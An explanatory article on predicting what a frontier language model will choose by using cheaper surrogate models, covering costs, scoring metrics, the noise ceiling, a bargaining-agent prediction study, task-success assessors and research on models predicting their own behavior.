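# Predicting a frontier AI model's choices with a cheaper model

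## What it means to predict a model cheaply, and how success is measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces more text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They now answer questions, refuse some requests, negotiate prices, write software and operate computers, all of which involve choices that other people may want to know in advance. For example, a safety team wants to know a model's choices before its release, and a buyer who negotiates through a bot would like to know what the seller's bot will accept.

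The direct way to find out what a model will do with an input is to run the model on it. Predicting the model cheaply means getting all or most of the answer from something that costs much less. The model being predicted is the target model, and the cheaper predictor is the surrogate. A surrogate may be a small language model trained on the target's past answers, or a statistical model fitted to a few features of the situation.

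### Why running the model is expensive

Providers charge by the token. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning as output. At this price, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 40 cents, and the one-word "yes" that follows adds 0.004 cents.

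How long a model reasons depends partly on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks commercial models, ran the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, on the same tests at five effort levels. The model produced 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest level and 143.7 million at the highest, where the average task cost $3.76. For a later version of the test set, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cost of $10.85 per task, or $4.47 at the lowest effort, and an output speed of about 62 tokens per second. At that speed, the 10,000 tokens of reasoning take close to three minutes.

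Tool use adds to the cost of running a model. An agent is a model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result, and issuing the next. A single run can depend on hundreds of these tool calls, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The growing record of the run also goes back into the model as input again and again. Runs are slow as well. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from about 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the fastest entry in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, averages 0.6 minutes per task.

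A surrogate can cost far less than the frontier model it predicts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports a cost of $3.48 per task for Claude Fable 5 and $0.03 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on one group of business tests, a more than hundredfold difference. Whether a surrogate can also be accurate is a harder question.

### What an outsider has to work with

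Frontier developers rarely release their models' weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model. Customers instead use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send prompts to the provider over the internet and receive text back. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of black-box access as the ability to submit a prompt and receive an output without seeing the model's internals, possibly with a limit on the number of queries.

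A predictor therefore has the prompt and any past answers someone has collected. Some APIs also return the model's token probabilities. These are very useful when the choice is the next token, because one call then gives the probability of "yes" instead of a single yes or no.

They help much less when the model reasons first. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies how models respond to threats (the "surrogate" in its title is a decoy goal, not a surrogate model). It points out that even with full access to the model, computing the probability that it finally gives in is infeasible, because that probability is a sum over the astronomically many lines of reasoning the model might have written. In practice the probability has to be estimated by sampling, which converges slowly. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical model that gives in 2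 times out of 10. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, at 95% confidence, and narrowing the range to five points either way would take around 250 runs of the model on a single prompt.

Past answers can also serve as training data. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. One sends N prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the target M, records the answers, and then looks among the candidate students H for the one whose own answers differ least from them:

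$$M' = \arg\min_{m \in H} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(m(x_i), M(x_i)\big)$$

L measures how far apart two outputs are. Zhao and colleagues give this same formula for model extraction, the security literature's name for copying a model without its owner's permission. Behavior cloning is the corresponding method for actions. The student trains on a record of another agent's choices and the situations in which it made them ("offered $5,000 in round four, it declined"), and learns to make the same choice in the same situation.

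The choice of training and test prompts also matters. The developer has an advantage here because it can replay real users' conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see these conversations because they are private.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting the model" can mean at least seven things, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

- The next token. Many tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and context, so a small model will get a good share of them right.
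- The full text of an answer. This is far harder because errors compound. A surrogate that matches 95% of tokens, with independent errors, reproduces a 100-token answer exactly 0.6% of the time.
- A property of the answer, such as its length or its language. Countless different texts share the property, so the surrogate can be wrong about almost every word and still get it right.
- A yes/no choice: whether the target accepts an offer or refuses a request.
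- An agent's next action, out of a menu that may be short (three moves in a game) or practically endless (any command in a terminal). Predicting a whole run brings back the compounding problem, and each action changes the situation in which the agent picks the next one.
- Success on a task. A separate model that predicts this in advance is an assessor. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for such predictors, require that an assessor not look at the target's output. An assessor can be right that the target will fail without having any idea which wrong answer it will give.
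- The rate of a behavior over many inputs, for example how many conversations in 100,000 contain a lie about a tool.

A forecast of a rate can be exactly right even when many individual predictions are wrong. If the target refuses 50 of 1,000 prompts, a surrogate that predicts 50 refusals, all on the wrong prompts, still gets the rate right. Errors on single inputs cancel in the total, which is one reason OpenAI could forecast the rates of unwanted behaviors with a typical error of a factor of 1.5 without claiming to predict any one conversation.

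With plain sampling, it takes over 100,000 runs to estimate the rate of a behavior that occurs about once in 1,100 outputs to within 10%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a method that uses a small surrogate model and takes only 1,900 to 3,700 runs of the target. The method raises the threshold in steps, using the most extreme tenth of each batch of samples to seed the next, and multiplies the fractions to estimate the rate. But the estimate depends heavily on the surrogate. For the target Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of outputs that degenerate into repetition was 5.0% with one small Qwen model as surrogate and 0.09% with another.

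### Scoring a predictor

The simplest score is agreement, also called fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the surrogate's output matches the target's. It doesn't measure whether the output is correct, so if the target outputs 54 for 7 × 8, the surrogate must also output 54 to match.

Agreement means little without the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the target's most common behavior. Suppose again that the target complies with 950 of 1,000 prompts and refuses 50. Always guessing compliance would be 95% accurate but would identify no refusals. Two other measures help distinguish a useful predictor from this strategy. The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the predictor identified. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliances that it wrongly called refusals. Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

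| Predictor | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "comply" | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Predicts "refuse" at random, 5% of the time | 90.5% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Catches 40 of the 50 refusals, with 95 false alarms | 89.5% | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |

The predictor with the lowest accuracy is the only one whose predictions carry any information about the target's choices. J reflects this because it measures how much the prediction varies with the actual choice. Its value is the same whichever of the two choices counts as the "hit". J also matters to an agent in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which the agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice. If the target always refuses or never does, J is undefined because one of the two rates has no cases to count.

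Many predictors output a score instead of a yes or no, and J then depends on the chosen cutoff between yes and no. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the target refused than to a randomly chosen prompt that it answered. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. If a predictor outputs only yes or no, and ties count as half, the AUC is (1 + J)/2, so the last row of the table has an AUC of 0.85. Pacchiardi and colleagues favor the AUC for comparing targets because its values for random and perfect predictors don't change with the base rate.

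AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often the target refuses. Among prompts to which a predictor assigns a 70% chance of refusal, the target should refuse about 70%. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A predictor that assigns the overall refusal rate of 5% to each of the 1,000 prompts is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

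The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), so 0 is the best score. The constant 5% forecast scores 0.0475, which looks excellent only because refusals are rare. PredictaBoard therefore includes a rescaled version in which guessing the average scores zero.

For a quantity like the size of an offer, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative R².

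These scores can differ sharply even for one predictor on one set of games. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) prompted a large language model with up to 16 of a bargaining agent's earlier games and asked what the agent would do next. The language model reached an AUC of about 0.77 when predicting whether the agent would accept the current offer, but its median R² was −0.3 when predicting how much the agent would offer next.

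A model can also be highly predictable and still be a bad choice of target. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model that always fails would rank first on predictability alone, because its results are so easy to predict. They propose measuring the share of tasks on which the assessor can let the target proceed while keeping the target's error rate below a set limit, such as 5%.

Every score holds only for the inputs it was measured on. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) simulates 17 agents that repeatedly choose whether to retard, stay or advance based on where the others stand, so 100 steps take 1,700 model calls. A surrogate fitted to replace those calls correctly predicted "stay" when the others stood in a symmetric pattern. But it also predicted "stay" on the patterns that arise when agents actually interact, where the language model moved.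 The researchers had to revise the surrogate before testing it against 44 new runs. They treat predicting the model's choices on held-out inputs under controlled conditions and replacing the model in live runs as separate tests, which seems right for surrogates generally.

### The noise ceiling

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. No predictor can foresee these random picks, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

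For a binary choice it is easy to derive. Say the target answers "yes" to a given prompt with probability p, and the predictor, knowing p exactly, says "yes" with probability q. The two match with probability

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

This is a straight line in q, so its maximum is at an endpoint. The best policy is to always name the more likely answer, which succeeds with probability max(p, 1 − p). The highest expected success rate on a set of prompts is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over the set.

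Suppose the target makes its most common choice with probability 0.99 on 80% of prompts and 0.6 on the other 20%. The ceiling on agreement is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.912. A surrogate with 90% agreement on these prompts can improve by at most 1.2 percentage points, although 90% would be a mediocre result for a target that always made the same choice when given the same prompt.

A single run of the target also falls short of the ceiling. Two independent runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which averages 88.8% over the same prompts. A surrogate that always predicts the more likely answer would therefore match the target's next run more often than another run of the target would. Achieving the same accuracy with the target itself requires running it several times per prompt and taking the majority answer.

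The ceiling is easy to overestimate from a few samples, because they make the target look more consistent than it is. If the target is equally likely to give either of two answers to a prompt, the more common answer will still make up 62% of ten samples on average. Researchers can remove most of the noise by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable token. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for certifying a large model's average error with help from a smaller one, does this throughout. At temperature 0, the ceiling is 100% in principle, but the result describes the model only at that setting, and the deployed model may use a different one.

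### When a surrogate pays for itself

A trained surrogate costs money before it saves any. Someone has to buy N answers from the target to train it on, and then pay for the training. After that each prediction is cheap. Setting the total cost of this route equal to the cost of simply asking the target every time gives the number of predictions at which the surrogate breaks even:

$$\text{break-even} = \frac{N \times \text{target cost} + \text{training cost}}{\text{target cost} - \text{surrogate cost}}$$

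If the surrogate needs 10,000 target calls at $0.05 each and $100 of training, it costs $600 before its first prediction. Each prediction then costs $0.0005 instead of $0.05, a saving of $0.0495, so the surrogate breaks even after about 12,100 predictions. After 100,000 predictions, it has cost a total of $650, compared with $5,000 for asking the target each time.

Using a cheaper surrogate barely changes the break-even point. Even at ten times the price per call, $0.005, the surrogate would break even after about 13,300 predictions. Most of the cost is in the training answers, and the break-even count can never fall below the number of those answers, N. Someone who needs 5,000 predictions and 10,000 training answers would therefore spend less by running the target. These figures also assume that the surrogate handles every case. If it is unsure about one prediction in ten and passes those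 to the target, it breaks even after about 13,500 predictions at the original price.

Actual savings vary with the setting. In *CELEUS*, which pairs Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-70B, among others, the gain depends on how the models are run and what the target's results cost. Some surrogates also need very little new data. Shapira and colleagues' predictor adapts to a new agent from at most 16 of its games, because it also uses a large existing record of other agents' games.

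### Three views

Researchers disagree about how well an outside predictor can do. Some think a model's behavior is regular enough that the predictor can learn it from the situation and some past choices, without running the model. Others think a model can predict its own behavior better than an outsider can, even one trained on the same record of what the model did. Still others think that, at least on some inputs, the only way to find out what the model will do is to run it.

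## The view that behavior is regular enough to predict without running the model

A language model uses billions of numbers to compute a choice, but the choice may depend on only a few facts about the situation. Suppose a seller's bot receives an offer of $5,000. Whether it accepts probably depends on what the item is worth to the seller, how many rounds remain and how this offer compares with earlier ones. A predictor that has learned how these facts relate to the bot's choices doesn't need to reproduce the bot's reasoning or wording.

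People who hold this view also expect agents to resemble one another. Nearly any agent will reject a terrible offer and accept a generous one, so a record of how other agents behaved already helps to predict a new one. What remains is the way this particular agent differs from the rest, perhaps by driving a harder bargain, and a few of its past choices may be enough to reveal that. In symbols,

$$P(\text{accept}) = f(x, \theta)$$

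where x stands for the features of the situation and θ for a short description of the agent. The predictor learns f from many agents and estimates θ from a handful of the target's own decisions. Speculators, which are fast models that guess a slower agent's next action so that work on it can begin early, depend on the same kind of regularity.

### A test with bargaining agents

Shapira and colleagues tested this idea directly with the predictor that adapts to a new agent from at most 16 of its games. They have in mind a buyer's bot that meets an unknown seller's bot. The buyer can't see the other bot's model, prompt or code, or query it in advance. It has only a record of K complete games that the other bot played, where K is 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

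The agents play two games from GLEE, a benchmark of economic games in which players exchange messages. In bargaining, two agents divide a fixed sum of between $100 and $1 million. One proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection they swap roles, and in most versions the delay reduces what each will get. In negotiation, a seller and a buyer haggle over the price of one item, each with their own valuation of it. Either can walk away, which the researchers count as a rejection.

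The training data come from a tournament among 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini, from six providers. All 13 played under the same prompts and made about 197,000 accept-or-reject decisions in more than 60,000 games.

The test agents came instead from a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 student teams competed for a $2,000 prize. Every team had to build on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but the teams wrote their own prompts, control logic and fallback rules. There are 91 test agents, but each revised version counts as a new agent, so they are not all independent designs.

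The training agents thus differ in their underlying model, while the test agents differ in what the students built around the model. This is a demanding test of transfer, because a predictor that had learned only the quirks of the 13 tournament models would do badly on the students' agents. The test is also narrow, because all the students' agents belong to one model family. Some of these agents' decisions also came from hand-written rules, and those decisions may be easier to predict than a language model's own choices.

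### How the predictor works

The predictor treats each decision as a row in a table. The columns fall into four groups:

- The state of the game, in 24 columns for bargaining and 25 for negotiation. They include the round, the current offer, and the offers and responses of the last five rounds. Values that are private to either player stay blank.
- The dialogue. A small text encoder turns the messages of the round into 384 numbers, and a standard compression method reduces these to five.
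- The "Observer". This is a small language model with one to two billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. It reads the public state of the game and the dialogue, in a prompt that breaks off exactly where the word "accept" or "reject" would come next. The researchers throw its answer away and keep its hidden state, the internal numbers that it has computed by that point.
- The identity of the agent that made the decision.

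The Observer is "frozen", so the researchers don't train it for this task. It also doesn't receive the target's earlier games. Only the last component, TabPFN, adapts to the target. TabPFN is a model pretrained to make predictions from tables. It takes a set of rows with known outcomes and predicts the outcome of a new row without retraining. Here the known rows are up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 tournament models plus the target's decisions in its K earlier games. The identity column marks which of these rows belong to the target.

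Running the method takes little compute. Computing the hidden states of three Observers for about 200,000 decisions took 80 hours on a workstation GPU, or roughly 1.4 seconds per decision for all three. TabPFN then handles up to 500 decisions in 10 to 30 seconds.

Shapira and colleagues compared the full predictor with two simpler ones. One used the same table without the Observer columns. The other was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted with the current game and the target's K earlier games to predict what the target would do next.

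### How well it predicted

The table shows how the scores change with the number of earlier games. AUC measures predictions of whether the target accepts the current offer, and R² measures predictions of the size of its next offer.

| Prediction | Predictor | K = 0 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts? Bargaining (AUC) | Full predictor | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
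| Accepts? Negotiation (AUC) | Full predictor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Accepts? Negotiation (AUC) | Prompted Gemini | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Next offer, bargaining (R²) | Full predictor | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Next offer, negotiation (R²) | Full predictor | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Next offer, negotiation (R²) | Prompted Gemini | −8.0 | −3.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

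The K = 0 column is perhaps the best evidence for the view. The predictor had no information about the target and had learned only from how other models played, yet it reached an AUC of 0.81 in negotiation. Agents built by different people on different models therefore seem to share much of their behavior.

Earlier games raise the AUC by 0.16 in bargaining but by only about 0.04 in negotiation. A plausible reason is that a price above the buyer's valuation is a bad deal for any buyer, whereas whether 40% of a shared sum is acceptable depends largely on the agent. For offers in negotiation, however, earlier games raise R² from 0.56 to 0.86, so agents there differ more in what they ask for than in what they will accept.

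At K = 16, the full predictor's AUC in bargaining was 0.831, which is 4.0 points better than the table without the Observer and 6.1 points better than prompted Gemini. In negotiation, its AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.803 for the table without the Observer and 0.785 for prompted Gemini. The Observer also reduced the typical error of offer predictions in bargaining by 14%, from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split. It made almost no difference to offer predictions in negotiation, because the table without it already had an R² of 0.857.

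With an AUC of 0.83, the predictor still ranks a rejected offer above an accepted one about one time in six. No predictor could remove all of this error, because the agents know valuations that the predictor can't see and may choose partly at random. The experiment doesn't separate these causes from the predictor's own mistakes.

The R² values also need careful interpretation. They are medians over agents, which Shapira and colleagues chose because the predictions for a few agents were so inaccurate that they would have dominated an average. Only 20 agents had enough varied data for the test of offers in negotiation.

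### Which features matter

The researchers then removed groups of columns to see which ones the predictor needed. These are the AUCs for accept-or-reject decisions at K = 16, with Google's Gemma-2-2B as the Observer.

| Columns | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.831 | 0.826 |
| Without the Observer | 0.791 | 0.803 |
| Without the dialogue encoder | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Without the game state | 0.778 | 0.615 |
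| Without the agent's identity | 0.779 | 0.817 |
| Game state and identity only | 0.796 | 0.779 |

The last row fits the view well. A predictor given only numbers, such as the round and the offer, did about as well as Gemini, which read the whole conversation (0.770 in bargaining and 0.785 in negotiation). These agents wrote each other persuasive messages, but most of what could be predicted about their decisions could be predicted from the numbers.

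In the same table, the AUC for negotiation falls to 0.615 without the game-state columns, so the Observer can't replace them. A game's rules define which facts are relevant, but most situations in which people would like to predict a model have no ready list of such facts. A real purchase involves delivery dates, warranties and the seller's reputation, and a request to a chatbot can be about anything. One can compute a hidden state for any text without such a list, but Gemma's hidden state alone gave an AUC of 0.701 in bargaining and only 0.536 in negotiation, which is close to guessing.

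The Observer's benefit in negotiation may also be smaller than the headline figure. In a separate comparison on the same agents, the baseline scored 0.827 with the game state alone and 0.803 with dialogue and identity columns added, so the extra columns seem to have made it worse. Compared with the game state alone, the Observer added 1.1 points with Gemma and 3.6 points with Qwen3-1.7B. The gain holds up better in bargaining, where it was 3.7 points with Gemma.

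The students' games covered just 10 versions of bargaining and 8 of negotiation, all within the range of rules the tournament models had played under. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a relevant source population, such as those models. To predict a new kind of choice, someone would first have to collect thousands of examples of other agents making it.

### Why the large model did worse when prompted

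Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the targets' choices less well than a statistical model assisted by a much smaller language model, even though most of the targets were running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or a smaller model in the same family.

The difference in data explains part of the full predictor's lead over Gemini. TabPFN could learn from up to 3,000 decisions by other agents, while Gemini was given only the target's K games. At K = 0, Gemini had only its prior assumptions about how a bot would behave, and its AUC in negotiation was 0.49, no better than chance. The table without the Observer still beat Gemini at K = 16, by about 2 points in each game, so roughly a third of the full predictor's lead did not depend on hidden states.

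Gemini also has to write its prediction as text, which works tolerably for "accept" or "reject" but badly for amounts of money, where its R² is −8.0. A model that writes a number token by token can produce a plausible offer without being good at minimizing the average error, which regression methods are built to do.

The third factor is the difference between Gemma's hidden state and its answer. Gemma's probability of accepting, used directly as the prediction, had an AUC of 0.548 in bargaining and 0.403 in negotiation. Adding this probability to the game-state columns in bargaining raised the AUC from 0.756 to 0.767, while adding the hidden state raised it to 0.793. The probability is a single number reflecting what Gemma itself would do, but the hidden state contains much more of what Gemma has computed about the situation. TabPFN can learn from the labeled rows how that information relates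 to what other agents do.

However, the researchers had switched off Gemini's reasoning in this comparison to save money. In a small pilot with reasoning switched on and five target agents per game, Gemini's AUC in bargaining at K = 8 rose from 0.792 to 0.860, about the same as the full predictor's 0.857. In negotiation at K = 0, it rose from 0.492 to 0.700, higher than the full predictor's. At K = 16, the full predictor stayed ahead in both games, and reasoning made Gemini worse in negotiation. With only five agents per game, some of these changes are probably noise.

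The pilot cost about $31 for 4,010 predictions, or less than a cent each, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is far behind the best models of late 2026. The results therefore support only the narrow claim that a few thousand labeled decisions and a cheap statistical model can beat a mid-sized language model that answers without reasoning first. They don't show that prompting a large model is a poor way to predict an agent.

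### Predicting whether the target will succeed

A larger body of work applies the same idea to success on tasks, which is what assessors predict. Assessors rely on some questions being harder than others in ways that one can describe before anyone has tried to answer them.

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) built an assessor on explicit descriptions of difficulty. They wrote 18 rating scales, most of them for a kind of ability or knowledge a question may demand, such as logical reasoning or natural science. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, a classic psychology puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved without Sally seeing. It might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions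 from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people.

The same scales can describe a model. An ability of 4 on a scale means the model is expected to solve half of the questions at level 4. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has a quantitative ability of 4.5. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, has a quantitative demand of 2, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. The hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has demands of 4 to 5 on some of the scales, and the model gets 13.3% of it right.

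To predict success on single questions, Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of assessor for each of 15 target models:

- A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with the demand ratings as input. It also received a measure of how hard it is to guess the right answer by luck.
- A random forest with the question's embedding as input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, in this case the average of standard vectors for its words.
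- A copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, fine-tuned to read the question and predict success.

They tested these on questions from tasks in the training data, and on tasks and whole benchmarks that were not. The table shows the average AUC over the 15 targets, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Some of the figures come from the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

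| Test questions | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The choice of assessor hardly matters on familiar tasks, but the one based on embeddings fails on new benchmarks. With GPT-4o as the target, its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. It had probably learned mainly to recognize benchmarks. GPT-4o got 98.9% of the questions right on a test of date arithmetic and 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark, so an assessor can do well by recognizing chemistry questions and predicting failure, but this doesn't help with a benchmark it has never seen.

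Predictions from the demand ratings stayed more accurate because the ratings describe what makes a question hard rather than its topic. Their predicted chances of success were also closer to the actual success rates on new benchmarks, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

Even so, the drop varied by target. For GPT-4o, the AUC of the demand-based assessor fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early reasoning model and the most accurate of the 15, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard questions, which makes it difficult to learn where a strong model starts to fail. That shortage must be far more serious for current models, and Zhou and colleagues expect to have to extend the scales beyond level 5.

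Training the demand-based assessor for one target took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a GPU, but the 4 seconds don't include the ratings. Each new question needs 18 ratings from GPT-4o, which could easily cost more than asking a small target the question. The method makes more sense for expensive reasoning models, especially since one set of ratings serves every target. It may also work with fewer ratings, because in the preprint six of the scales predicted success nearly as well as the full set.

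### When all the questions come from one benchmark

PredictaBoard, a benchmark for assessors by Pacchiardi and colleagues, reports much less encouraging results. The researchers combined 41 target models with four kinds of embedding and three standard classifiers, making 492 pairs of target and assessor. The training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Most pairs scored close to chance, and only a few came near an AUC of 0.7. Small language models fine-tuned as assessors did no better.

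Zhou and colleagues' embeddings reached about 0.8 on familiar tasks, but the same approach did badly here, probably in part because of the choice of questions. Across 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, an assessor can raise its score by distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. Within a single exam that advantage mostly disappears, and the assessor has to predict which of two similar questions the target will miss. The lower figure is therefore the better guide for predicting a model's success on one fairly uniform stream of work.

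It also limits how useful these assessors are as a safeguard. When the target had to be right at least 80% of the time, the best assessors could still let it proceed on a good share of the questions, unsurprisingly, since the best target was already right 75% of the time. At 90% the share fell sharply, and above 95% it was close to zero for every pair. On BIG-Bench Hard, another set of difficult tasks, the results were worse and different pairs performed best.

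These are simple baselines, and the benchmark is meant to encourage better ones. Its rules also allow assessors to use the target's internal activations, which none of the 492 pairs did. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would answer questions correctly and only marginally beat random guessing.

### What to train an assessor on

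Training assessors differently may improve them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, found that an assessor often predicts a quantity better when it trains on a different one.

Suppose the target estimates the energy consumption of households, and the assessor has to predict the squared error of each estimate. An error four times the average counts 16 times as much as an average one when squared. The assessor then spends most of its effort on a few extreme cases, and those are often flukes that nobody could have foreseen. The alternative is to train it on a measure that levels off, such as the logistic error

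$$L = \frac{2}{1 + 3^{-e/m}} - 1$$

where e is the size of the error and m is the average error. An average error gives L = 0.5, and an error four times as large gives about 0.98, so it counts only twice as much. After training, one converts the assessor's predictions of L back into squared errors.

With one common type of assessor, this detour beat direct training on most of the ten datasets tested. Similarly, when targets output probabilities, assessors often predicted the target's quadratic score (a rescaled Brier score) better if they were trained on the logarithm of the probability that the target gave to the correct answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured success by how well the assessor ranked the cases, and the improvements were often small. Their targets were decision trees and related models working on tables of data, so it is not yet known whether the trick works for language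 models.

### Predicting success is not predicting the answer

When an assessor correctly predicts that a model will get a ten-option question wrong, the model could still choose any of nine answers. A correct prediction of success identifies the model's choice only for someone who already knows the right answer, and people tend to pay for an expensive model when they don't know it.

Many choices, such as whether a bot should accept $5,000, have no right answer, so rating how hard the decision is won't show which option the bot will choose. The high scores of assessors are therefore weak evidence that a cheaper model could predict a model's choices. The bargaining experiment bears on that question much more directly.

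The two lines of work might still be combined. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, written by a co-author of the General Scales study, describes a future extension of the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The new scales would have to rate the features of a situation that make a model more or less likely to make a given choice, much as the existing ones rate what makes a question hard.

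## The view that a model predicts itself better than outsiders can

The predictors in the bargaining and exam experiments had no information about their targets beyond records of what the target or similar agents had done. A model that predicts its own behavior contains the weights that will produce the choice, so it might be able to work out what it would do in a situation that no record covers. It would then have privileged access, which is information about a model's behavior that the model can use and an equally informed outsider cannot.

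Privileged access would limit how well any surrogate can predict the target. More of the target's answers improve a surrogate that merely lacks data, but one that lacks access would stop improving well short of the target's accuracy at predicting itself. The claim concerns realistic amounts of data, such as tens of thousands of answers, because an outsider with unlimited data could in principle imitate any model.

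*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, adds the condition that the model needs "appropriate elicitation". This has often meant fine-tuning the model on questions about itself. The review cites evidence for and against the view.

### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

A model can predict itself well without privileged access, for example because nearly every model would give the same answer. A fair test therefore compares the model's predictions with those of an outsider that has the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind that later studies still use, although the models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) are now old.

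The researchers asked each model about a prompt without having it answer the prompt. In one question, they gave the model the series "1, 4, 6" and asked whether its next number would be even or odd. They checked the prediction by giving the model the series itself in a separate conversation, at temperature 0. Other questions were about the second character of the model's answer, or whether it would favor the option that brings in more money. The researchers always asked about a property of the answer, because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the word "suppose" in the question and just respond to the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

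The comparison had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on about 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with the correct answers. Call the result M1.
2. Fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1.
3. Ask both models about M1's behavior on tasks that neither saw in training.

The training and test tasks came from different datasets, but the properties stayed the same. For example, a model learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions and then had to predict the second character of the next animal in a list.

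| Target | Accuracy of the target itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain them either. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama hardly rose after 10,000 examples, leveling off at 35.2%. This plateau is the best evidence of a limit on outsiders' accuracy that more data won't remove, but it comes from a single pair of models.

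The self-predictions were still poor. Both models were wrong about themselves more than half the time, even though the noise ceiling at temperature 0 is close to 100%. Before training, GPT-4o had scored 32.6% on its own behavior, about the base rate. By that standard, Llama had learned little about GPT-4o from its 30,000 examples. GPT-3.5 beat an outsider by only 0.8 points.

The models also learned to predict how often their answers would have a given property, although training had shown them only their most likely answer, with no frequencies. For example, if a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character of its answer is "a". On the animal task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after it was trained to predict itself. Cross-prediction training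 reduced the gap only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

### When the target's behavior changes

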